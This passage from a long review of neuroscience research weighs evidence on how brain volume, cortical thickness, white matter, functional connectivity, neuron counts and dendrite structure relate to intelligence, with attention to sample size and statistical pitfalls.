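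The result is weak evidence against an effect of brain size, because Corley and colleagues adjusted for intracranial volume. They were in effect comparing people with equally large skulls, which removed most of the difference in overall brain size. The remaining difference was in how much grey matter people had for their skull size, which in participants aged 38 to 72 partly reflects how much tissue they had lost.

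Even without that adjustment, the effect through brain size should be small. Given the genetic correlation of 0.24, variants that raise g by one SD should raise brain volume by about 0.25 SDs. If each SD of brain volume adds 0.18 SDs of g, that increase in volume would raise g by 0.25 × 0.18, or about 0.045 SDs, which is less than 5% of the variants' total effect. A sample of 5,000 could easily be too small to detect it.

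Elliott (2018), in *A Polygenic Score for Higher Educational Attainment is Associated with Larger Brains*, studied genetic variants linked to education in four samples totaling 7,965 people. The study found some evidence that brain size explained part of the link between those variants and test scores. This is more consistent with brain size having a small effect on scores than with it having none. Most of the genetic influence on IQ must work in other ways, perhaps including through mildly harmful mutations that don't change brain size.

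### Men and women

Men have larger brains than women on average, so they would score higher if volume alone determined ability. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (Sandu, Waiter and colleagues, 2022) compared the sexes in three groups, with each person's g expressed on the IQ scale. The table compares the measured gap with the gap predicted by a slope of 5 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume.

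| Group | Men's mean brain volume (cm³) | Women's mean brain volume (cm³) | Difference in volume | Predicted male advantage in g | Measured male advantage in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore, India, aged 20–22 | 1,127 | 998 | 12% | 6.0 | −2.9 |
| Aberdeen, Scotland, aged 60–66 | 1,122 | 1,002 | 11% | 5.7 | −3.7 |
| UK Biobank, aged 45–79 | 1,187 | 1,073 | 10% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Women scored slightly higher in Mysore and Aberdeen, though neither difference was statistically significant. Men scored slightly higher in the UK Biobank, where the tests were brief and covered reaction time, reasoning and memory for pairs of cards. Test publishers often drop or balance questions that favour one sex, so men and women score roughly equally on standard IQ tests partly by design. This practice is unlikely to explain why a predicted gap of five or six points disappears or reverses.

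Within each sex, people with larger brains still tended to score higher. In Mysore the correlation between brain volume and g was 0.29 for women and 0.15 for men, but only 0.12 for everyone together, because the sexes differed greatly in brain volume but not in scores. Sandu and colleagues found a stronger link in women in all three groups. Pietschnig and colleagues, with far more data, found that the link was equally strong in both sexes.

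Women may make up for smaller brain volume with a different arrangement of tissue. Their cortex is thicker on average, and in Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much*, Gideon Nave, who led one of the UK Biobank studies, suggested this as a possible reason for the equal scores. He added that many other things could be going on. Sandu and colleagues found that men's brains fold more intricately overall, so folding does not explain the equal scores. Body size may account for some of the gap in volume. Brain volume and height correlate at 0.55 in the UK Biobank, and some of the extra brain tissue in larger people may do nothing for test performance.

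The comparison rules out a pure size account, in which brains of equal volume would have equal ability on average whatever their other features. Size could still have a causal effect among people whose brains are otherwise similar. In the wheat example, if two valleys sowed different strains, more fertiliser would raise the harvest in each, but the valley that used more might harvest no more than the other. The causal slope therefore describes the effect of changing size while the rest of the brain's design stays the same.

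### The causal share of the slope

Lee and colleagues found a within-family correlation of 0.18, which implies about 3.5 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume (0.18 × 15 × 10 ÷ 7.8). That is 70% of the raw slope of 5 points. Jansen and colleagues' genetic estimate of 3 points is 60% of the raw slope.

The true share could be higher. Head circumference correlates with brain volume at only 0.72 to 0.86. Unless Lee and colleagues' correction already allowed for this, their correlation of 0.19 for head size would correspond to 0.22 to 0.26 for brain volume, close to the raw figure. The share could also be lower, because illnesses that affect only one sibling would inflate the within-family correlation, and genes that affect brain size and scores separately would inflate the genetic estimate.

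The causal effect is probably 50% to 90% of the raw slope, with 70% as the best single estimate. Each extra 10% of brain volume would therefore raise IQ by 2.5 to 4.5 points, most likely about 3.5.

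## Scans of cortical thickness and connectivity

The causal estimate is that a 10% increase in brain volume adds about 3.5 IQ points. A brain one SD larger than average for a person's sex would therefore add fewer than 3 points, so most of the difference in IQ between people must have other sources. Scanners can also measure cortical thickness, the condition of the white matter and how much different regions tend to be active together. Researchers have linked all of these to test scores, but many of the links weakened when they scanned more people.

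### Thickness and surface area

The cortex is a folded sheet, and its volume would equal its surface area times its thickness if the thickness were the same everywhere. To measure both, software finds the boundary between the cortex and the white matter, then the outer edge of the cortex, and lays a fine mesh of points over each. Thickness is the distance between the two surfaces, and surface area is the area of the mesh.

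People with a larger cortical surface tend to have higher g, but the link with thickness is much weaker. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* pooled 38,379 adults from three British cohorts. The standardized slopes, which we can read much like correlations, were 0.178 for total cortical volume, 0.154 for surface area and 0.073 for average thickness. Squaring them implies that area accounts for about 2.4% of the variance in g and thickness for about 0.5%. The link with thickness only just reached statistical significance.

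The average for thickness combines positive associations with g in some places and negative ones in others. People with higher g tended to have a thicker cortex at the front tip of the temporal lobe and a thinner one in parts of the frontal and occipital lobes near the midline. The slopes at individual points on the cortex ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Thickness and surface area were most strongly associated with g in different places.

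Genetic evidence on thickness is just as mixed. In *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, a genetic tendency toward higher cognitive ability was associated with a thicker cortex in one strip of the parietal lobe in childhood, but a thinner cortex there in early adulthood. The researchers tested many regions at several ages, so some reversals like this one are probably due to chance.

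### Thickening and thinning in childhood

Shaw, Greenstein and colleagues (2006), in *Intellectual ability and cortical development in children and adolescents*, offered a different explanation for the weak link. They took 629 scans of 307 people aged from nearly 4 to 29, scanning more than half of them at least twice, about two years apart. Across the whole group, cortical thickness had almost no correlation with IQ. But children with higher IQs mostly had a thinner cortex before about eight and a half, and mostly a thicker one between then and about twelve. The link was weaker in adolescents and young adults.

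The team then divided the participants into three IQ groups and fitted a growth curve to each. The clearest differences were in the frontal lobes. The table shows when the cortex was thickest in one area on the right side.

| Group | IQ range | Age at peak thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 83–108 | 5.6 years |
| High | 109–120 | 8.5 years |
| Superior | 121–149 | 11.2 years |

The superior group's cortex started out thinner than the other groups' in this area, thickened until about age 11, and then thinned faster. The high and average groups did not differ significantly, so the result comes mainly from the superior group. Shaw told Science News, in *Smarty Brains*, that thickness at any one age reveals "next to nothing" about intelligence, and that the course of development matters instead.

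If Shaw and colleagues are right, a study that scans children only once could find a negative, zero or positive correlation between cortical thickness and intelligence, depending on the children's ages. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* illustrates this with their data, in which the correlation was zero across the whole sample but negative in early childhood and about 0.3 in late childhood.

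Later work has cast doubt on the growth curves. According to *Structural brain correlates of non‐verbal cognitive ability in 5‐year‐old children*, recent studies suggest that the cortex reaches its greatest thickness very early, possibly before the age of two. In that case, no group's cortex should still have been thickening at eight. The apparent thickening may be due to movement, because young children fidget more in the scanner and a blurred scan can make the cortex look thinner. The same study also found that five-year-olds with higher non-verbal ability had a thicker cortex, whereas Shaw and colleagues had found a mostly negative link at about that age.

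### Which regions matter

Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory in 2007, after comparing many brain-imaging studies. In their account, regions towards the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, the parietal lobe combines this information, and the frontal lobe works with the parietal lobe to test possible answers. Intelligence would then depend on these regions and the white matter connecting them. The studies agreed only modestly, with no region appearing in more than 60% of them.

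Cox and colleagues tested the theory on their UK Biobank volunteers by measuring the volume of 48 cortical regions on each side of the brain. All 96 volumes correlated positively with g, with an average correlation of 0.116. The strongest correlations, up to 0.216, were in parts of the frontal lobe, and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, had a correlation of about 0.20. Correlations in the parietal regions were weaker, at 0.066 to 0.100, which fits the theory poorly. This may be partly because the researchers' map assigned some tissue to the occipital lobe that is labeled parietal on other maps. The thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex that barely appears in the original theory, had a correlation of about 0.25.

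Larger brains have larger regions, so these regional correlations repeat much of the link with total volume. Cox and colleagues chose the best weight for each cortical region using people scanned in Manchester, then applied the weights to people scanned in Newcastle. The weighted score correlated with g at 0.244 in Newcastle. Total brain volume alone correlated with g at 0.276 in the full sample, so knowing the sizes of individual regions did not improve the prediction.

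### The trap of overlapping predictors

Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024), in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, tried to explain why some researchers found clear links between IQ and cortical thickness while others found none. They attributed the disagreement to the way many studies set up their regressions. A scan gives tens of thousands of thickness values per person, one for each point on the cortical surface mesh, and standard software handles this most easily when thickness is the outcome. Researchers in these studies therefore predict thickness from IQ, age and sex, and read the coefficient for IQ as the strength of the link.

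That coefficient can mislead if the regression leaves out brain volume, as Shaw and colleagues' did. Suppose thickness were related to IQ only because people with larger brains had a slightly thicker cortex, with a correlation of 0.2 between volume and thickness. If brain volume and IQ correlate at 0.28, thickness and IQ will correlate at 0.2 × 0.28, or 0.056. In a study of 10,000 children, that would be more than five standard errors from zero, so the researchers would report a highly significant link that came entirely from brain size.

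Adding brain volume to the regression creates another difficulty, because volume and IQ are correlated. The data therefore contain fewer people who are high on one and low on the other, which makes the two effects harder to separate. Lewis and colleagues concluded that this makes the coefficients impossible to interpret, but that seems too strong. When two predictors correlate at r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − r²). For r = 0.3 the increase is only 5%, while for r = 0.9 the standard error more than doubles. Brain volume and IQ are far too weakly correlated to make the coefficients uninterpretable, so omitting volume is the more serious error.

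Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by reversing the analysis. They predicted IQ from age, sex, scanner type and brain volume, then added thickness and checked whether the predictions improved for people the model had not seen. They ran 16 versions of each test, combining four learning methods with four ways of dividing up the cortex.

Among 373 adults, adding thickness to the models raised the correlation between predicted and actual IQ by 0.052 on average, but the change ranged from −0.084 to 0.193 across the 16 versions. Among a few hundred people aged 6 to 20, it lowered the correlation by 0.117 on average. In both samples, the models used hundreds of thickness values, so they could easily fit noise.

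The largest sample, 3,964 American children aged 9 to 11, gives less support to the researchers' conclusion that thickness adds nothing reliable. In this sample, the version with the median result gained 0.107 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.146), although the average size of the errors did not clearly fall. But these children's scores came from a 2019 competition in which 24 teams tried to predict reasoning scores from scans, after the organizers had adjusted the scores for age, sex and other background factors. The winning team's predictions correlated at only 0.03 with the scores the organizers had held back. Thickness may carry a little information beyond brain volume, but nobody has used it to make useful predictions.

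### White matter

Ordinary MRI shows how much white matter a person has but little about its fibres. Diffusion MRI examines the fibres by measuring the random movement of water molecules, which travel more easily along a bundle of parallel fibres than across it. The scanner applies a magnetic field that varies in strength along one direction, which tags molecules according to their position, and a moment later it reverses the tagging. The reversal returns molecules to their original state only if they have not moved along that direction, so movement along it weakens the signal. The UK Biobank scanners repeat this for 100 directions, using voxels two millimetres across.

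From these signals, software estimates how fast water spreads along three perpendicular directions in each voxel. Call the three rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and their average m. The average is the mean diffusivity. A second measure, fractional anisotropy, expresses how strongly the water favours one direction:

fractional anisotropy = √1.5 × √[(λ₁ − m)² + (λ₂ − m)² + (λ₃ − m)²] ÷ √(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

Fractional anisotropy is 0 if water spreads equally in all directions. If the rates along three perpendicular axes are 1.7, 0.3 and 0.3, it is about 0.8, a typical value for a dense bundle of parallel fibres. Researchers usually take high anisotropy and low diffusivity as signs of orderly, well-insulated fibres, though a voxel where two healthy bundles cross also has low anisotropy.

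In the UK Biobank, people with higher g had slightly more orderly white matter. Cox and colleagues combined measurements from 27 fibre tracts and found correlations with g of 0.090 for anisotropy and −0.066 for diffusivity. The strongest correlation for any single tract was about 0.11. The links were strongest in the fibres connecting the thalamus with the cortex, followed by the long fibres connecting distant parts of the cortex, as the parieto-frontal theory would predict. The volume of healthy-looking white matter correlated much more strongly with g, at 0.246. In a model that included the volumes and both diffusion measures, the diffusion measures added nothing significant.

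Some researchers study the brain's whole network by treating regions as points, connecting them with lines and counting the steps on the shortest path between each pair. The network's efficiency is the average of 1 ÷ steps over all pairs. If region A connects to B and B to C, the three pairs score 1, 1 and 0.5, and the efficiency is 0.83. A direct line from A to C would raise it to 1. In 2009, two small studies linked higher IQ to shorter paths, one using wiring traced from diffusion scans and the other using functional connectivity, the tendency of regions' activity to rise and fall together.

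Part of the apparent efficiency of functional networks comes from building them out of correlations. If activity in region A correlates with activity in region B at 0.8, and B with C at 0.8, then A and C must correlate at 0.28 or more, whether or not any signal passes between them. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* warns that short paths and tight clusters in such networks may reflect the properties of correlations rather than the organization of the brain.

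More recent work follows connectivity as it changes during a scan. Ng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional...*, measured how consistent a person's connectivity stayed within each recurring state, how much it differed between states, and how closely it resembled the group average. They concluded that people with higher g have more stable, efficient and typical patterns. The study describes these patterns but does little to explain what causes them.

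### Predicting scores from functional connectivity

Functional connectivity is measured with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. In most studies, people lie still with no task while the scanner records the whole brain about once a second. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, divided the brain into 394 regions and averaged the signal within each. They correlated the signals of every pair of regions, which gives 77,421 connections per person. Because small head movements distort the correlations, they discarded every frame in which the head moved by more than 0.08 millimetres.

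Researchers then train a model to predict a person's test score from their connections. A simple model multiplies each connection's strength by a weight and adds up the results. Because there are far more connections than people, many different sets of weights would fit the training scores perfectly, even if the scores were random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights. Ridge regression, for example, minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors plus a constant times the sum of squared weights. A larger constant makes the model rely more on patterns that many connections share.

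The model has to be tested on people who were not in its training data. A typical procedure splits the participants into ten groups, trains on nine and predicts the scores of the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been tested. Researchers choose the size of the penalty using only the nine training groups. They also need to keep relatives in the same group, because having a test subject's sibling in the training data could inflate the accuracy. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. Across the models that Marek and colleagues tried, it averaged 0.46 in the training data and 0.17 in new people.

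Emily Finn and colleagues popularized the approach in 2015 with *Functional connectome fingerprinting*. They found that a person's pattern of connections is distinctive enough to identify that person in a group from a second scan, and that the patterns also predict fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Networks in the frontal and parietal lobes contributed most to both identification and prediction. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018) used resting scans to predict g and found that the predictive connections were spread widely across the brain.

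Other teams have since predicted fluid intelligence with lower or higher accuracy, depending on their methods. *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* reports a correlation of 0.22 in 318 people. The frontal and parietal networks again contributed most. In *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions*, another team mapped brain regions separately for each person instead of using one standard map, and reached 0.303. This team held out whole families for testing and controlled for head size, so the result shows that connectivity predicts differences in fluid intelligence that head size does not.

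The best recent accuracies are higher. Marek and colleagues reached 0.39 for crystallized intelligence, which covers vocabulary and acquired knowledge. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, reached 0.45 for a combined cognitive score by training on data from 700 young adults in the Human Connectome Project. Squaring 0.45 gives about 20% of the variance.

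### Why small samples mislead

Marek and colleagues also tested how reliable the links between single brain features and test scores are, using data from about 50,000 participants in the UK Biobank, the Human Connectome Project and an American study of almost 12,000 children. In the children, they correlated millions of measurements of cortical thickness and functional connectivity with cognitive and mental health scores. The median absolute correlation was 0.01. Only 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a second group of children was 0.16. Total brain volume predicts test scores better than any of these individual features.

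Measurement noise explains some of this weakness for connectivity but very little of it for thickness. Thickness measurements have a reliability above 0.96, while connectivity measurements have a reliability of 0.48 in the children's study and 0.39 in the UK Biobank.

The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that 99% of estimates from samples of that size fall within 0.52 of the true correlation, so two such studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same link. Publication bias, which inflated the early estimates for brain volume, is a greater danger here. Stricter significance thresholds make the inflation worse, because only the most extreme flukes can pass.

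In *Cortical Structure in Nodes of the Default Mode Network Estimates General Intelligence*, Yadav and Purushotham (2025) scanned 44 healthy young adults and reported correlations of −0.52 to −0.25 between cortical thickness and g in certain regions. In the pooled analysis of 38,379 people, the strongest negative correlation anywhere in the cortex was −0.08. A study of 44 people would usually miss a true correlation of −0.08, and if it did detect one, its estimate would be at least three times too large.

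Larger samples help only gradually. Marek and colleagues found that even with 1,000 participants, half of the significant links appeared at least twice as strong as they really were. With almost 2,000 people in each of two groups, only 25% of the links that were significant in the first group were also significant in the second, compared with about 5% for groups smaller than 500.

The warning drew objections. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that the problem is most severe when researchers test one brain feature at a time, and that models combining many features can give repeatable results with far fewer people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, proposed better study design as another remedy. Marek and colleagues had themselves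 found that combined models predict better, and they defended small samples for studies that follow the same people over time or test the effect of a treatment.

The dispute matters less for brain volume, where samples now run to tens of thousands and the link to intelligence is comparatively strong. It matters a great deal for claims that a particular region or connection makes people more intelligent. Such a result from a few dozen people is very little evidence until someone replicates it in thousands.

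### Longer scans or more people

Researchers can also improve their predictions by scanning each person for longer. Using Human Connectome Project data, Ooi and colleagues found that predicted and actual cognitive scores correlated at 0.33 with 200 people and 14-minute scans. The correlation rose to 0.45 with 700 people and 14-minute scans, but only to 0.40 with 200 people and 58-minute scans.

The researchers explained this with a formula that combines two sources of error. The model's weights are uncertain because it was trained on only N people, and this error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Each person's measured connections are also noisy because the scan lasts only T minutes, and this error shrinks in proportion to 1/(N × T). Longer scans reduce only the second error, so they eventually stop helping, while adding people continues to help. For scans of up to 20 minutes, most of the error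 comes from this noise, and doubling the scan time helps almost as much as doubling the number of people. The formula accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy across 76 traits in nine datasets.

Recruiting and testing each person costs money however short the scan, which affects the choice between longer scans and more people. For a team with $1 million, paying $500 per hour of scanning and another $500 per participant, Ooi and colleagues calculate that the best scan length is 34.5 minutes, which allows about 1,270 people. Ten-minute scans would allow about 1,700 people but give worse predictions. Averaged over many such scenarios, 30-minute scans were the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans.

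The accuracy of 0.45 came from 700 people, so more data could raise it. But each added person or minute of scanning helps less than the one before, so another tenfold increase in data would raise accuracy less than the last one did.

### How much all the scans predict together

Cox and colleagues put five structural measures into one model of g: the volumes of grey matter, healthy-looking white matter and damaged-looking white matter, and the two diffusion measures. Together they explained about 6% of the variance, less than the 7.6% explained by total brain volume alone. The five measures should explain at least as much as total volume does, because the three tissue volumes add up to almost all of it. The shortfall is probably because the model estimated only some of the correlations among the brain measures.

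The extra measures clearly helped in older people. Among those over 63, the five together explained 13.6% of the variance, against 9.5% for total volume alone. An earlier study of people in their seventies, by Ritchie, Booth and colleagues, found that a similar set of measures explained 18 to 21%, against about 12% for volume. White matter damage varies more between people in old age, so measuring it explains more of the differences in their scores. These higher figures therefore partly reflect how well people's brains have aged, rather than what made them more or less able in their prime.

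For young adults, the best guide is the result from Ooi and colleagues, who used functional connectivity to predict 20% of the differences in test scores. Correcting for unreliable tests would raise this only to about 22% if the scores had a reliability of 0.90. We cannot simply add the 8% or so that brain volume explains, because connectivity may already carry some of the same information. Scans of healthy adults before old age thus predict roughly a fifth of the differences in test scores at best, and some of that likely reflects schooling or how alert people were in the scanner.

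## Tissue studies: neuron counts and cell structure

A cubic millimetre of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cortex, holds about 44,000 neurons, based on the density in BioNumbers' *Neuronal density in the neocortex*. A voxel in an ordinary brain scan is that size, so it has one brightness value for tens of thousands of cells. A voxel with 30,000 large neurons could look the same as one with 50,000 small ones. Differences in the cells may therefore explain some of the variation in test scores that scans do not. To see cells, researchers have to stain slices of tissue and examine them under a microscope, using tissue taken after death or, for a few small pieces, during surgery.

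### Counting by sampling

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting a few hundred in a chosen sample and scaling up. They used to count cell outlines in thin slices, but this method counted large neurons too often because they span more slices than small ones. Correcting for this required guesses about the cells' size and shape.

Stereology, a set of sampling methods that spread from the 1980s, avoids the guesses. Researchers set a hemisphere in agar, cut it into slices 7 millimetres apart and measure the area of neocortex on each slice. They multiply the total area by 7 millimetres to get the volume. To find the density, they take thick sections and focus the microscope down through a known depth, counting each neuron only at the level where it comes into focus, so that large and small neurons each count once. Volume times density gives the total number of neurons.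 In the best-known set of human brains, the average volume was 489 cubic centimetres, according to BioNumbers' *Volume of the neocortex*. At 44 million neurons per cubic centimetre, that makes 21.5 billion neurons.

In another version of the method, researchers count the neurons in a known fraction of the tissue and divide by the fraction. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives figures for four brains. In one, the team counted 325 neurons after sampling 0.5% of the sections, 0.002% of the area of those sections and 38% of their depth. That is about one part in 26 million, which implies 8.6 billion neurons. The reported total is 17 billion, twice as many, which is what we would expect if the sample came from one hemisphere. The team put the sampling error at 4%.

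Another method is to dissolve the brain tissue into a liquid and count the cell nuclei in drops of it. The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain comes from using this method on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. *Eighty-six billion and counting* describes only one other such count, in five women aged 71 to 84, who averaged 67 billion.

Neuron counts from different laboratories don't agree well. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Those averages differ by more than most pairs of people do, so only counts that one team made with one method can show how much people vary.

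### The spread between people

The largest such set of neuron counts is Danish. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, counted neurons in the brains of 94 people from the general population who had died between the ages of 18 and 93. Women averaged 19 billion neocortical neurons and men 23 billion, with a great deal of overlap between the sexes. Individual counts ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, more than a twofold difference.

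In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, tickybob (2025) estimates how much compute separates ordinary people from geniuses, starting from a standard deviation (SD) in neuron count of 10 to 17% of the average. The post cites no sources for this range, but a rough check against the Danish data suggests it is reasonable. Ninety-four people drawn from a bell curve usually span about five SDs, so the Danish range of 17.3 billion neurons implies an SD of about 3.5 billion, or 16%. Removing the gap between men and women leaves about 13% within each sex. Smaller samples give similar figures: 12% among five 80-year-old men in *The total number of neurons in the human neocortex*, and 8% among four older people without dementia in Bundgaard, Regeur and colleagues (1996), *Cell volume of neocortical neurons from patients with Alzheimer's disease*.

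Neuron counts differ less with age. In the Danish data they fall by 9.5% between ages 18 and 93, or about one neuron a second. But the study compared different people, born decades apart. Peters (1998) points out that average height rose by about a millimetre a year across generations and that brain weight rises with body weight, so the oldest people may have had smaller brains even when young. Pakkenberg and Gundersen found no effect of body size on neuron number, which weakens this objection.

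Neuron density was about the same in men and women, so women's smaller brains contain fewer neurons. Equal neuron counts therefore cannot explain the sexes' equal test scores.

### Does a larger brain have proportionally more neurons?

Davidson's forecast uses a rule, taken from the Danish data, that neuron count rises with about the 0.77 power of brain volume. A brain 10% larger would then have 7.6% more neurons, at a slightly lower density. The averages for men and women do not fit this rule. Across the four lobes that Walløe and colleagues list, men's neocortex was 18% larger in total than women's and had 18 to 21% more neurons, which implies an exponent of 1 or slightly higher.

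The two averages don't show how neuron count scales with brain size among people of the same sex, where the exponent could well be lower. Errors in measuring volume also lower a fitted exponent. Among the five women whose whole brains were liquefied, the lightest brain had almost the highest neuron count and the second heaviest had the lowest, but most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and five brains could produce such a pattern by chance. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* reports only weak links among individual mice between the size of a brain structure and its number of cells. So 0.77 is possible for individuals, though the summary figures don't confirm it. The choice between 0.77 and 1 hardly matters when comparing two ordinary people, but a brain ten times larger would have 5.9 times as many neurons with an exponent of 0.77 and ten times as many with an exponent of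 1.

With either exponent, volume is a loose guide to neuron count. Within one sex, the SD of brain volume is about 7.8% and the SD of neuron count about 13%. Solving the slope formula for the correlation between the two gives 0.77 × 7.8 ÷ 13, or 0.46, with an exponent of 0.77, and 0.6 with an exponent of 1. These figures are rough because the two SDs come from different samples and the neuron count includes some sampling error, but they don't support tickybob's assumption that volume is a reasonably close proxy for neuron number.

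### Neuron counts and IQ

At least one team has compared neuron counts with tested IQ, and it found no significant correlation. In *Is There a Correlation Between the Number of Brain Cells and IQ?* (2021), Songthawornpong, Teasdale and colleagues studied the brains of 50 Danish men who had died of causes other than brain disease. All had taken the Danish military's mental test, which correlates very highly with IQ. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* describes this comparison as the obvious next step after the work on brain size, but its writer knew of nobody who had tried it.

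*UK Biobank Study of Thousands of Brains Finds Negligible Correlation* (2024), a blog post by a writer who doubts that the brain produces the mind, quotes the results. The men's IQ did not correlate significantly with their number of neurons or of three kinds of glia (the brain's supporting cells), or with the volume, area or thickness of their neocortex. Every correlation was below 0.2. The blogger takes this as proof that people with more brain cells are no more likely to be smart.

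A sample of fifty brains is too small to prove that. If the observed correlation were 0.2, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.45. If the true correlation were 0.28, the same as for brain volume in the UK Biobank, a sample this small would give a significant result only about half the time.

The result does count against the stronger claim that brain volume goes with higher IQ only because larger brains have more neurons. Volume tracks neuron count loosely, so if the claim were true, neuron count would have to correlate with IQ more strongly than volume does. Dividing the correlation between volume and IQ (0.28) by the correlation between volume and neuron count (0.6 or 0.46) gives an expected correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, higher than the Danish data allow. But the well-established link between cortical volume and IQ also did not appear in these 50 brains. Changes in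 the brain between the test and death may have obscured both links.

People with Alzheimer's disease can lose most of their mental ability while keeping the usual number of neocortical neurons. Walløe and colleagues report a normal number in people with severe Alzheimer's, and Bundgaard and colleagues counted an average of 19.7 billion in five Alzheimer's patients and 18.6 billion in four people without dementia. Walløe and colleagues also report that people who died of AIDS without dementia had significantly fewer neocortical neurons than normal.

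Newborns support the same point, since they already have about 20 billion neocortical neurons, roughly as many as an adult, in a brain less than a third of the adult weight. Later growth is mainly in the glia, the insulation and the connections between neurons. *Aging and the human neocortex* puts the total at about 150 trillion synapses, or some 7,000 per neuron, near the top of the range that Millidge's figures allow. One reader of tickybob's post compared the similar neuron counts at birth and in adulthood to an AI model having as many parameters before training as after it.

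### Neurons from living patients

Surgeons who treat epilepsy or tumours deep in the temporal lobe sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach the diseased part. For *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues collected such tissue from 46 Dutch patients aged 18 to 66. The patients had taken a full IQ test shortly before the operation, typically within a week. The tissue reached the laboratory in ice-cold fluid within 15 minutes, with its neurons still alive.

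The team filled pyramidal neurons with a dye and traced their dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's signals. They reconstructed 72 neurons from 25 patients. Patients with higher IQs had greater total dendrite length (correlation 0.51) and more branch points (correlation 0.46).

They also recorded from 129 neurons in 31 patients while injecting current to make them fire. A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, and when the pulses come close together, the voltage rises more slowly in the later ones. In patients with IQs above 100, the voltage in pulses fired at 20 to 40 a second rose 84% as fast as in the first pulse, compared with 74% in patients with IQs below 100. Across all 31 patients, IQ correlated with the speed of the rise at 0.41 for the first pulse and 0.46 for pulses at 20 to 40 a second, and with the share of speed retained at 0.37.

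Dendrite size and pulse speed may be connected. A large dendritic tree draws off more of the current where a pulse starts, which makes the voltage there change faster. In the team's computer model of their 72 reconstructed neurons, the larger ones could time their pulses to inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while small ones could do so only up to about 200. In the real tissue, neurons with longer dendrites slowed down less, with a correlation of 0.55 across 21 neurons. This mechanism is plausible, and it is better evidence than a correlation with IQ alone would be. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* adds that the genes associated with intelligence are especially active in pyramidal neurons.

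### How far to trust 25 patients

The correlation of 0.51 is almost certainly too high. With 25 people, only a correlation above about 0.40 is statistically significant, so this result may be inflated in the same way as the early estimates for brain volume. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.75. The team also had a median of only two neurons per patient, which must give a noisy measure of a person's typical dendrites. If the reliability of that measure were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.51 would imply a true correlation of 0.72, far above any found for a brain feature in a large sample.

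The patients' scans are another reason for doubt. Cortical thickness in the temporal lobe correlated with their IQ at about 0.36. The team treated this as a sign that the patients resembled healthy people, because other researchers had also found a positive link. But in the large pooled study of healthy adults, the strongest correlation at any point on the cortex was only 0.13. Either chance or illness inflated the correlations in this group.

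Illness may have affected both the patients' IQ scores and their neurons. Their average IQ was 90, and nine of the 46 scored 72 or lower, where a typical group of that size would include one or two. All but five were taking epilepsy drugs. Seizures and some of these drugs can lower test scores, and long illness might also affect how neurons grow. The researchers found that neither IQ nor the cell measurements were related to how long a patient had been ill, how often seizures came or what the diagnosis was, but with so few people, those checks would miss a moderate effect.

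The tissue lets researchers examine human cells directly, which scans of healthy volunteers cannot do, and the findings give other researchers a specific hypothesis to test in more patients. The data cannot show how large the effect is in healthy people, whether it extends beyond one part of the temporal lobe, or whether long dendrites come before high ability or develop through years of study. Even if the estimate is right, dendritic length would account for only 26% of the variance in IQ, so the commentary *What single neurons can tell us* expects other features of the brain to play an essential role.

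### Do brighter people have sparser dendrites?

*Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* (Genç, Fraenz and colleagues, 2018) seemed to point the other way. The study used diffusion MRI on the cortex of 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40. Its method treats the water in each voxel as a mixture of water inside neurites (dendrites and axons), which moves only along them, water in the space around them, and free fluid. The share inside neurites gives their density, and the directions in which that water moves show how widely they fan out.

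People who did better on a reasoning test had slightly less dense neurites (correlation −0.13) that fanned out less (−0.21). The team repeated the analysis on 498 people from the Human Connectome Project and found correlations of −0.10 and −0.15. Both samples showed the usual positive correlation between scores and cortical volume, at 0.20 and 0.19. The agreement between samples makes the negative correlations more credible than most in this field, but neurite density explains only about 1% of the variance in scores, and fanning out 2 to 4%.

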